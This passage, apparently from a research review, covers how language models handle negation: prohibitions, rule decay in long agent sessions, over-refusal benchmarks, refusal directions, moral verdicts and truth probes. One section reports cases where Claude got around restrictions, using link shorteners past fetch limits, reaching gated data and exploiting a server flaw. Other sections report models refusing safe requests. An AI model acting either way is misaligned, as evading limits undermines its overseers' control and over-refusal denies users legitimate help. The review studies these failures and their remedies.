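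| Do not mention white bear | 0% |
| Do not mention flowers | 12.3% |

The prohibition worked, but a linear probe could still detect the forbidden concept inside the model. The signal was usually weaker than when the prompt asked for the concept, but far stronger than when the prompt didn't mention it. Some of that signal comes from the words of the rule, since the main measure averages over every token. The signal also appeared when the rule described the concept without naming it, as in "a large white mammal living in arctic regions".

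A model told to avoid white bears needs some representation of them, so detecting the concept inside the model doesn't mean the instruction failed. The descriptions did move slightly toward the forbidden concept, with a measured similarity 0.012 higher than without any rule. When the rule banned self-harm, for example, the model often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. These experiments don't show whether the internal representation causes this drift or helps the model comply.

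### Why models do well at Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word for others to guess, without using the related words listed on a card. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on 194 Italian Taboo cards. The prompt banned the listed words and any word with the same root, and limited descriptions to 30 words. Without the ban, only 34.0% of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions avoided the forbidden words. The table shows the share of descriptions that followed the rules with the ban in the prompt, and with two kinds of software that block forbidden words as the model writes.

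| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Fixed list of blocked tokens | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Check each finished word | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |

People who described the cards met the same strict standard 82.1% of the time when speaking spontaneously and 97.5% of the time when they had time to think. By that measure, a model with only 4 billion parameters does about as well as a person.

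Lower pressure explains part of the contrast with Rana's results. Without the ban, Gemma avoided all five of a card's forbidden words 34.0% of the time. If the words were equally likely and independent, each would have had about a 19% chance of appearing, because 0.81⁵ is roughly 0.34. Rana's curve gives an 8% chance of a violation for each word at that pressure, so about a third of the descriptions would break the rules. Gemma broke them on only 9% of the cards. The comparison is rough because it applies one model's curve to another model and a longer answer, but it suggests that something besides pressure matters. The obvious candidate is the freedom to paraphrase, since a 30-word description can usually avoid any given word without becoming wrong.

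Reasoning also seems to help. With it, gpt-oss-20b stopped using forbidden words exactly as listed and broke the rules only with related forms. However, Candussio and colleagues applied a repetition penalty only in the reasoning condition. This penalty lowers the scores of words that have already appeared, which would include any forbidden words the model listed while reasoning, so it may account for some of the rise from 72.2% to 97.4%.

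### Prohibitions in long conversations

Agents are models that take actions through software tools, and they may work under the same rules for dozens of turns. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, concludes that models follow prohibitions less often as such conversations go on but keep following requirements. The study used 4,416 simulated debugging sessions with 12 models. At turn 2 each model read a policy file with three requirements and five prohibitions, and at some later turn it had to write a detailed incident report. The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 followed each rule in that report, in sessions without extra tools.

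| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| End with a set phrase | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the decline comes from the prohibitions on bullet points and code blocks. A model would normally use both in a technical report, whereas it can easily avoid "however". Requirements can fail too. Qwen 3.5 ended its reports with the set phrase in no more than 47% of sessions at any depth. How strongly each rule opposes the model's habits could therefore explain the pattern at least as well as whether the rule is phrased as "do" or "do not". Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 sessions, so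 the decline isn't inevitable.

Gamage prefers the explanation that the model attends less to the policy file as text accumulates. The model may also be continuing the pattern of its own earlier replies, whether those began with "STATUS:" or slipped into bullet points. Gamage acknowledges that the study's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

Other results also conflict with a general rule that models stop following prohibitions before other instructions. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), three models had to follow formatting rules while solving maths problems. Adding the maths problems did not reduce compliance with bans on particular words, but it cut compliance with rules about how to end the response by up to 50 percentage points. There were only six items per type of rule.

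*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) reports a case in which GPT-5.4 recommended $349 headphones eight turns after the instruction "Never recommend any product priced above $50". It also reports that, after six turns, Gemini 3.1 Pro broke a requirement to answer in lists of three items. The transcripts alone don't establish that either model forgot its rule. A direct test would be to make the same request immediately after the rule and check whether the model complies.

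### System prompts, agents and many rules at once

Prohibitions are common in real software. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found at least one negative instruction in about 31% of the prompts it collected from program code, though such instructions make up only 7% of all the instructions. Many of these rules belong in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it.

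*IH-Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models kept to a system-prompt constraint when a user's request conflicted with it, using 99 scenarios and wording at three levels of strictness. Average compliance was 78.3% with the simple wording, 93.2% with a stricter one and 85.0% with the strictest. Models differed greatly. GPT 5.4 went from 98.4% to 100% between the first two levels, while Qwen 3 235B went from 33.1% to 70.6%. The strictest wording raised Qwen further, to 82.0%, but cut DeepSeek V3.1 from 88.6% to 41.1%, so more emphasis can also reduce compliance. The gains from stricter wording suggest that models often recognized the simple constraint but followed the user's request anyway.

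In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026), agents never used a forbidden tool in 840 runs, with either low or maximum reasoning. Xu and Wu gave 14 office tasks to two versions of GPT-5.6, with a target of 100% completion. Each task included one item that the agent could complete only by using a forbidden tool. In the invoice task, for example, that tool was "force_code", which the rules reserved for a manager.

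Most of those runs gave the agent little reason to break the rule, because it had set the difficult item aside before learning that the forbidden tool would count towards its target. It learned this while the item was still open in only 30 runs. There were no violations in those 30, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 10%. The result is still good evidence that current agents can understand a clear prohibition and follow it even when doing so somewhat hinders their goal.

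Compliance is harder when many rules apply together. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under complex constraints, every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.8%. Models most often broke limits on resources, such as the number of tool calls, and requirements for the final response. A model can fail most tasks in this way and still follow most of the rules. If it follows each of 14 rules 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it follows all of them only 49% of the time.

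### Does positive wording work better?

Developers often hear that they should tell a model what to do instead of what not to do. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", but didn't test the same rule in both forms. It found more firmly that models followed more than 99% of constraints that matched their usual coding habits, and did much worse on those that didn't. A prohibition usually targets something a model tends to do, so prohibitions may fail more often because of what they forbid, however they are worded.

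Measuring the effect of wording alone requires differently worded rules that mean the same thing. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on the number of words in an answer, which a program can check. The table gives average compliance over 100 tasks for 11 models.

| Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
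| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

Most of the negative versions did worse, but the double negative "Do not fail to" did as well as the plain instruction. The three best wordings all contain the phrase "exactly N words", so stating the target directly may matter more than avoiding "not". Some positive wordings also did badly. Across nine models, compliance was 54.9% for the plain instruction, 48.2% for a longer positive version and 36.7% for a positive version that put the number at the end. The worst negative wording was only slightly lower, at 33.8%.

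These results transfer poorly to rules like "Do not say Paris", which have no exact positive equivalent. "Use only general geographic terms" rules out Paris, but also Lyon and every other city. Positive rewordings often forbid more than the original rule, just as a contrary is a stronger claim than a contradictory. A developer who rewrites a ban this way may get better compliance but also forbid acceptable answers.

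### When an agent works around a restriction

Some agents break restrictions in ways that a misreading of "not" can't easily explain. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from the company's testing and internal work. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, used link shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact from the cases it had identified.

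An agent that hadn't registered a limit on its fetching tool would probably try the same address again. Switching to a shortened link shows that the limit influenced the agent's behaviour, so the problem is how the agent uses that information.

That doesn't prove the agent had a hostile aim, or any aim beyond its assigned task. It may have treated a blocked request as a technical obstacle, like a broken link, and looked for another route. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" more narrowly, for a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether the agent had been explicitly told to stay out, whether it could state that instruction when asked, and whether it still looked for a way around when doing so no longer helped with the task.

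### Remedies

**Rewording and reminders.** Rana suggests replacing a banned word with its category or with a positive instruction, but didn't test either. Avoiding the word could help only when naming it had raised its probability, which was true of at most 27% of the failures in Rana's data. Reminders make more sense for long conversations. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions before the turn at which a model usually starts to break them, or about every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3, but none of the study's three experimental conditions included reminders. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, a prompt format that made the rules more prominent raised compliance by 13 to 21 percentage points when models also had to process long news articles.

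A developer can train a model on conversations in which it must avoid a named topic. The training data should also include conversations about the same topic without the ban, or the model could learn to always avoid the topic. ALiT, which amplifies a shift the model already makes, might also help when the model registers a rule but other influences outweigh it, but not when the model never registers the rule.

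**Constrained decoding** sets the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity so that the model can't produce them. This raised Gemma's compliance at Taboo from 91.2% to as much as 98.5%. People also guessed the word from 38% of the descriptions written under constrained decoding, compared with 23% of those written with only a ban in the prompt. But it lowered the score of gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, which more often gave away the word it was supposed to describe.

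Blocking tokens can also forbid too much. One card banned the Italian phrase "per la miseria", and because it contains the common words "per" and "la", the software blocked 2,171 tokens. Checking each finished word and backing up when it breaks the rule avoids this problem. Neither method can enforce a ban on a meaning, so a model that can't write "price" can still write "forty dollars". In a task like Rana's, blocking "Paris" would guarantee compliance, but the model would then give a wrong capital.

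Candussio and colleagues also tried suppressing the forbidden concepts inside Gemma by steering its activations away from the matching sparse autoencoder features. Only 55.7% of the resulting descriptions followed the rules. Steering with the features that best detected the forbidden words was evidently not enough to control whether the model used those words.

**Output checks.** Checking what an agent does is often easier than checking how it interpreted an instruction. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) uses a language model to list every two-tool sequence that an agent's system prompt explicitly forbids. Ordinary code then compares each pair of consecutive tool calls with the list. The code doesn't have to interpret "not", but the language model could still misread it when writing the list. The check also covers only consecutive calls, so an agent forbidden to send an email after opening a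 confidential file could pass by making another call in between.

The most reliable way to stop an agent from using a tool is not to give it access. The invoice software in Xu and Wu's example could refuse "force_code" to anyone but a manager, whatever the agent understood or tried to do. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after its October 2026 findings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more selective safeguard, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a fixed permission, the classifier can miss an attempt.

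External limits work against all four causes of a broken prohibition, but only if they cover every route. A filter that checks the address an agent supplies, but not the page it leads to, will let through a shortened link to a forbidden site. A list of permitted sites is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also blocks sites the developer didn't think of.

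## Refusals and moral verdicts under negation

A prohibition specifies exactly what a model should avoid, whereas safety training leaves the model to distinguish harmful requests from safe ones. It can do this using a request's meaning or words that often occur in harmful requests. These methods give different results when safe and harmful requests share wording.

| | Alarming word | No alarming word |
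|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How can I poison my neighbour's dog? | How can I stop my grandmother from getting her insulin? |
| Safe | How can I stop my dog from eating rat poison? | How can I make sure my grandmother gets her insulin? |

A model that refused every request containing "poison" would handle only two of these four requests correctly. It would refuse the owner who wants to protect a dog and help the person who wants to withhold insulin. Checking for "stop" wouldn't help either, because the word appears in both a safe request about the dog and a harmful one about the grandmother.

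### Safe requests that look harmful

Over-refusal is the refusal of safe requests. *XSTest* (2023) measures it with 250 safe prompts of ten types, and adds unsafe prompts for contrast. The types include homonyms and figurative language, such as "execute a plan" and "kill time" (*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, 2025). GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the safe prompts (6.4%), about 13 of which concerned the privacy of fictional characters. None of the ten types is based on negation or prevention.

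The larger *OR-Bench* (2024) has a language model rewrite harmful prompts into safe ones that still look risky. Its rules forbid reversing the meaning with "however" or "but", or adding reassuring words such as "legal". This excludes some of the clearest ways to show that a request is about preventing harm, so OR-Bench scores are little help in measuring how models handle negation.

Models can refuse safe prompts almost as often as harmful ones. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning turned off. It refused 98.6% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts, but also 88.6% of the 1,319 safe prompts in the benchmark's hard subset. On about 250 of these safe prompts, chosen because most of the tested models refuse them, refusal rates ranged from 13% for Llama 3.2 3B to 94% for Qwen3.5-9B. The largest of the eight models had 27 billion parameters,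 and none was a closed commercial model.

A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on a test with only safe prompts. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) therefore includes both safe and unsafe prompts for each of its types, 580 in total.

The clearest results on negated harm come from images. *MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) pairs 300 images with harmless questions. A third of the images show something harmful while opposing it, such as a prohibition sign over a scene of domestic violence. Another third only look risky, such as a map that happens to include a gun shop. The table gives refusal rates based on human judgments.

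| Model | Looks risky | Negated harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, web version | 2% | 3% |
| Gemini Advanced, web version | 45% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus, web version | 46% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, developer version | 56% | 76% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, developer version | 30% | 68% |

Four of the five models refused negated-harm questions much more often than apparent-risk questions. They may have failed to take the prohibition sign into account, but domestic violence is also a more sensitive topic than a gun shop on a map, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations. The developer version of Claude 3 Opus refused 44% of the negated-harm questions, less than half the web version's rate. All of these models date from 2024, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to how current chatbots behave.

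### How harmless wording comes to trigger refusals

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to the examples used in safety training. One example is a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. Training the model to refuse this request links refusal to the fraud, but also to "create a video" and "Can you help me".

To measure this, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts into safe ones that kept the harmless content. They then trained a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything. It refused 4% of the safe rewrites before training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When they gave 80% of the training weight to answering ordinary benign prompts, it still refused 71%. This fell to 45% with rewrites that moved further from the original wording.

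Like these rewrites, a request to prevent harm shares most of its words with a request to cause it. A model learns which of those words matter from closely matched pairs of requests, not from general examples of helpfulness, much as an embedding model learns from hard negatives to separate a sentence from its negation.

Xue and colleagues tested this by training the model to answer safe prompts built from the harmful ones. After training on 248 such examples, the model refused 59% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, compared with almost 100% after training on about 22,000 general examples. On school maths problems, refusals fell from 96% to 1%. But the model also complied with 8% of the harmful requests in one test, up from 1%.

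*Safety for Whom?* (2026) used pairs of prompts about the same event or institution, one asking for facts and the other for persuasion. Adding these pairs sharply reduced over-refusal, while refusal of the harmful requests stayed high.

### How much a single word matters

*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) estimated which words contributed most to false refusals, and words related to theft or insults ranked high in several model families. Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated harm word to the end of 130 requests from a pool labelled harmful, all of which the eight models had answered at least some of the time. This raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

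This doesn't prove that the models ignored meaning, because an added word can change the request. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues added words such as slurs and sexual terms to harmless prompts, and Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate rose by 37 points. In 98.6% of those refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted.

Words that suggest a good purpose did not have that effect. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 words from six groups, including defence, education and containment. No group reliably lowered refusal, and the containment words raised it by 7.5 points. A single word at the end is much weaker than a full sentence about preventing harm, but the result suggests that hinting at a protective purpose doesn't offset an alarming topic.

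The models are nevertheless sensitive to context. Zhang and colleagues computed a direction from how harm words shift a model's activations just before it replies. In XSTest, "kill" contributed most to this direction in both the safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts. The direction still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.998, which would not be possible if the model reacted to "kill" the same way everywhere.

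So a model can distinguish a safe use of "kill" from a harmful one and still refuse both. For example, if safe prompts score 6 on average, unsafe prompts score 9, and the model refuses anything above 5, it ranks the two groups correctly but still refuses typical safe prompts. Base models fail in a similar way when "not an amphibian" shifts their predictions towards "dog", but not far enough.

In Qwen3.5-4B, the shift caused by a harm word also arises late, with nearly all of it coming from the second half of the model. MLPs contributed 73% of the shift. The model did not attend to the harm word more than to a neutral word of the same length.

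### Refusal and harmfulness inside the model

Research on refusal has focused on one direction in the residual stream. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that this direction largely governs whether chat models refuse. Many researchers assumed that it represents harmfulness, since most of the requests that models refuse are harmful.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues challenged that assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt. A few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn separate the two positions.

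At each position, they compared the model's mistakes with two reference groups, harmful requests that it refused and harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused lay closer to the harmless group at the end of the request, but closer to the refused group at the end of the prompt. The first position therefore seems to reflect mainly harmfulness, and the later one mainly the decision to refuse.

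Alarming words alone can't easily explain this pattern. Wrongly refused requests tend to contain such words, so if the activations at the end of the request reflected only vocabulary, these requests should have resembled the harmful group.

The difference between harmful and harmless requests at the first position gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. Adding either direction to a harmless request makes a model refuse, so refusals can't show what each one represents. Zhao and colleagues needed a question for which "harmful" and "refuse" lead to different words:

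1. They gave the model a request, such as one about making a cake, and asked whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
2. Without any intervention, the model answered "No".
3. With the harmfulness direction added, it answered "Certainly", as if the cake were dangerous.
4. With the refusal direction added, it still answered "No".

The fourth result is ambiguous by itself, because "No" is both the correct answer and a typical word of refusal. In a version with a harmful request, the correct answer is "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction produced "No". A direction that represented harmfulness would have supported "Certainly", so the refusal direction seems to promote the language of refusal instead.

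*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also found that the two representations are partly distinct in longer conversations. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness and trains models to couple the two directions.

When a model encodes harmfulness and refusal separately, it can fail in two ways on a request such as "How can I stop my dog from eating rat poison?" It may represent the request as harmful because it has not combined "stop" with "eating rat poison". Or it may represent the request as harmless but refuse anyway because the wording triggers the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues found that the second failure happens with some safe requests. Coupling the two directions would help with that failure, but if the model misjudged the harm, coupling would only make it refuse more consistently.

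None of these experiments compared requests that differ only in polarity. A researcher could easily do this by taking pairs of requests, one to cause a harm and one to prevent it, measuring the model's activations along the harmfulness direction at the end of each request, and checking separately whether the model refuses.

### Negated hate in moderation filters

Moderation classifiers face a similar problem in selecting posts to remove. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) includes two sets of sentences that contain a negation but need opposite labels. The negation creates the hate in the first set, as in a statement that the lives of some group "do not matter", and rejects it in the second, as in a statement that no member of the group deserves to die. The averages in the last column are calculated from the paper's results.

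| Classifier | Hate expressed by negation | Negated hate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First BERT model | 85.0% | 12.8% | 48.9% |
| Second BERT model | 60.7% | 12.0% | 36.4% |
| Google Jigsaw's Perspective | 96.4% | 3.8% | 50.1% |
| Two Hat's SiftNinja | 2.9% | 96.2% | 49.6% |

None of the four filters did meaningfully better than the 50% average that a filter would get by flagging everything. Perspective flagged nearly all sentences of both kinds, those that expressed hate through negation and those that negated hate, so it only seems excellent at catching the first kind. SiftNinja flagged almost nothing, so it only seems excellent at leaving the second kind unflagged. Perspective also wrongly flagged 84% of posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it, so its users risked silencing people who objected to abuse.

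These systems are old, and recent tests of this kind are scarce. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) keeps both negation categories in a newer set of test sentences. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports a related weakness in modern guard models, which check the requests and replies of chatbots. These models can treat the wording of a refusal as a sign that a reply is safe, because their training data almost never pair refusals with harmful content. This shortcut relies on words of denial, but the finding doesn't come from a test of polarity pairs.

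### "They should" and "They should not"

Models also give moral advice, and the wording of a question can affect their verdicts. Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. After each dilemma, the model had to agree or disagree with a proposal such as "They should X" or "They should not X". They also tested two more complicated wordings, and collected about 27,000 answers in total.

They counted a response as endorsing the action if the model agreed that someone "should" do it or disagreed that someone "should not", so a consistent model would endorse an action equally often under both wordings.

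| Apparent endorsement | Four small open models | Eight US commercial models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They should X" | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| "They should not X" | 77% | 34% | 21% |

The small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, changed most. Pairs of models gave the same verdict 73% of the time on "should" and 59% of the time on "should not".

Elkins and Chun summarise the instability with the Negation Sensitivity Index (NSI):

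NSI = highest rate of apparent endorsement − lowest rate of apparent endorsement

The index is 0 if the wording makes no difference and 1 if it moves apparent endorsement from 0% to 100%. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just worked in a shop that would be easy to rob. The US models agreed with "He should rob the store" 40% of the time and with "He should not rob the store" only 2% of the time. The second result counts as 98% endorsement of the robbery, so their NSI for this pair of wordings is 0.98 − 0.40, or 0.58. The Chinese models' apparent endorsement rose from 25% to 41%, an NSI of 0.16.

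The study's ranking of individual models uses all four wordings. One of the extra wordings, "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store", changes the goal and adds a condition, so the ranking measures sensitivity to wording in general. Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 1B had the highest index, 0.86, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest, 0.18. Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.71, was less stable than one of the small models. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it, a large improvement, but this comes from a single pair of models.

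### What "disagree" meant

The answers suggest a problem with the measure behind the 2% figure. Taken literally, the figure would mean that US commercial models almost never agreed that a man should not commit robbery.

"Should" and "should not" are contraries, so a model that considered an action optional could consistently reject both. Rejecting "should not" would then look like endorsing the action, which would raise apparent endorsement under that wording. To see how often this happened, Elkins and Chun had two people read 198 responses, including the explanations, and sort them into five categories. Only one response treated the action as permissible but not required.

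The same check exposed a larger error. Of the 102 responses counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) did not endorse the action, and in 25 of those the model's explanation opposed it. For example, a model might answer "disagree" to "He should not rob the store" and then explain that robbery is wrong. Its judgment of robbery seems clear, and the error seems to be in the label it chose. The response format may encourage this error, because models had to give their decision before their explanation.

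Elkins and Chun used the human labels to estimate real endorsement across all the models, and found that it fell from 34% under "should" to 26% under "should not". The large rise in apparent endorsement therefore doesn't show that negation makes models favour robbery. The estimates are rough because the sample contained few responses to the plain "should" wording. But the inconsistency is real, and it would affect any software that reads only the "agree" or "disagree".

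Elkins and Chun didn't test whether models follow instructions. A model whose answers about what a repairman should do are unstable may still reliably follow a rule against using a tool.

### Agreement bias and other answer habits

A model could also be inconsistent because it prefers certain answers. Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes whatever the question, is well known from surveys of people. Elkins and Chun's data allow a simple check. If p₀ is the rate of agreement with "should" and p₁ the rate with "should not", then

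answer bias = p₀ + p₁ − 1

A model that always agrees scores 1, one that always disagrees scores −1, and a consistent one scores 0. The Chinese models scored 0.16, a slight tendency to agree, and the US models scored −0.08. The small models scored −0.54, because they agreed with each statement only about a quarter of the time. A strong tendency to disagree could explain their results, but agreement bias can't.

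A tendency to answer "disagree" could also explain part of the drop in agreement between models. Most models reject most of the proposed actions, so a model with this tendency would match the majority on "should" statements and conflict with it on "should not" statements. The score can't distinguish this tendency from a failure to process "not", because a model that opposed the action and ignored the "not" would also disagree with both statements.

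Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several answer habits in ten newer models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Huang used two questions, one asking whether the model approves of a course of action and the other whether it opposes it, rather than adding "not". A consistent model should answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Huang compared how often a model chose a given course when "yes" expressed that choice and when "no" did.

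With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a difference of −0.91 when "yes" was listed first and about −0.49 when "no" was listed first, on a scale from −1 to 1 where negative values favour "no". The average, −0.70, measures the model's bias towards the word "no" itself. The order of the options shifts the difference from that average by 0.21 towards whichever option came last. These biases can reverse a model's apparent moral view even when the question contains no "not".

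Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, which revealed a different bias. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased in the yes-or-no test, at −0.08, but it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 regardless of the label. This bias is closer to true agreement bias, and it fell to 0.22 with more reasoning. Reasoning also removed most of Sonnet 4.5's bias towards "no", but in other models it reduced one bias and left another.

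Asking for answers in ordinary prose avoided most of these problems. Models stated a clear decision in 97.5% of cases, and two other models that read those decisions agreed on 99.3% of them. The results also matched the models' earlier ratings on numerical scales. Repeating Elkins and Chun's dilemmas in this format would show how much of the instability comes from "not" and how much from the forced choice.

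### Models as judges

Developers often use one model to grade another's safety, so a judge model that mishandles negation can miss the same mistake in the model it grades. Few studies test judges on polarity pairs. The Korean customer-support study described earlier did, and found Claude Opus 5.5 fully consistent in English but not in Korean.

Other evidence suggests that the judge's task matters a lot. Elkins and Chun used GPT-4o-mini to sort responses into the same five categories their human readers used. It matched the human labels 81% of the time, but never used the categories for uncertainty or refusal. GPT-5-mini labeled every response as support or opposition. Either judge would record a model's hesitation as a firm moral view.

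Judges do better when they compare concrete statements. Yoon and colleagues used one to decide whether a model had repeated its original answer when the question was negated, and the judge's labels closely matched those of three human readers. Huang's judges only had to report a decision that another model had already stated. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) concludes that judges may be better suited to clear surface signals than to questions that depend on context. Whether a sentence about poison is a request for harm or for protection depends on context, so a developer should test a safety judge on both the harmful and protective versions before relying on it.

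## Truth probes and negated statements

A truth probe reads a model's activations and predicts whether the statement the model has just processed is true. Researchers hope that such probes can reveal when a model asserts something false while representing the truth internally. However, several early probes did worse than guessing on statements containing "not".

### Training a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical procedure:

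1. They take 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false.
2. They run each statement through a model and record the activation at one layer, at the full stop that ends the sentence.
3. They subtract the average activation, then use 70% of the statements to fit a vector of weights, w.
4. They test the weights on the other 30%.

The probe's prediction is

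chance that the statement is true = σ(w · (activation − average activation))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The vector w is the truth direction for that layer. A simpler method, mass-mean probing, skips the fitting and uses the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that this difference works about as well on new kinds of statement and has more influence on what the model outputs.

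The full stop is a good place to probe because the model's activations there seem to summarise the sentence. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked it to continue with "TRUE" or "FALSE". They then patched in activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. The patches that influenced the answer were at the city's name, the statement's last word, its full stop and the end of the prompt. The full stop has an advantage over the last word because it is the same token in every statement, whereas activations at the last word sometimes mainly reflected the word itself, such as "China".

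A probe with thousands of weights might find a pattern in any data, so Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, repeated the procedure on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe scored AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 with the random weights and 1.0 with the real ones. The probes were therefore detecting something the model had learned in training.

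### Accuracy below chance

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used negation to test what a truth probe detects. They rebuilt an earlier probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, and applied it to LLaMA 30B, a Meta model with 60 layers. They trained the probe on statements about several topics, such as animals and cities, and tested it on a topic they had left out. Then they negated the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

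| Test topic and layer | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after training on some negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| Scientific facts, 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Scientific facts, 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies, 52 | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |
| Companies, 56 | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Companies, 60 | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%, and five of the six probes scored lower. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. One candidate they suggest is "true and contains no negation", but a probe for that feature would label every negated statement false and score about 50%. A probe that scores 37% has to rely on a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative statements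 and with falsehood in negated ones.

For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with labelled negations from the other topic. They considered the results surprisingly poor. But for scientific facts, the 550 negated statements made up only about 3% of the training data, so the probes could still fit most of it using a feature that works on affirmative sentences.

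### How "cities" and "negated cities" line up

Marks and Tegmark studied this with one dataset of statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and another of the same statements with "not" added. They suggest that the feature whose correlation with truth reverses between the two datasets could be close association, as between "Paris" and "France". When a city and country are closely associated, the affirmative statement is true and the negated one is false.

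The probability that a model assigns to a text behaves similarly. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability was 0.85 for the affirmative city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. For statements about the meaning of Spanish words, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country. A probe that detects likely text would therefore seem to detect truth on the affirmative statements and falsehood on the negated ones.

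Marks and Tegmark plotted both datasets along the two directions in which the activations vary most. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements in one dataset was opposite to that in the other. These directions were roughly at right angles around layer 12 and aligned in later layers. Model size had a similar effect. For statements that one number is larger than another and statements that it is smaller, the directions from false to true were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter one.

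If a model represents both truth and association, a probe trained only on affirmative statements can use either, because the two agree on every example. They disagree on the negated statements, so Marks and Tegmark expected training on statements together with their negations to help a probe generalise, even though the negations contain no new facts.

### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this picture into a simple model of the activations:

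activation = m + t g + t p s

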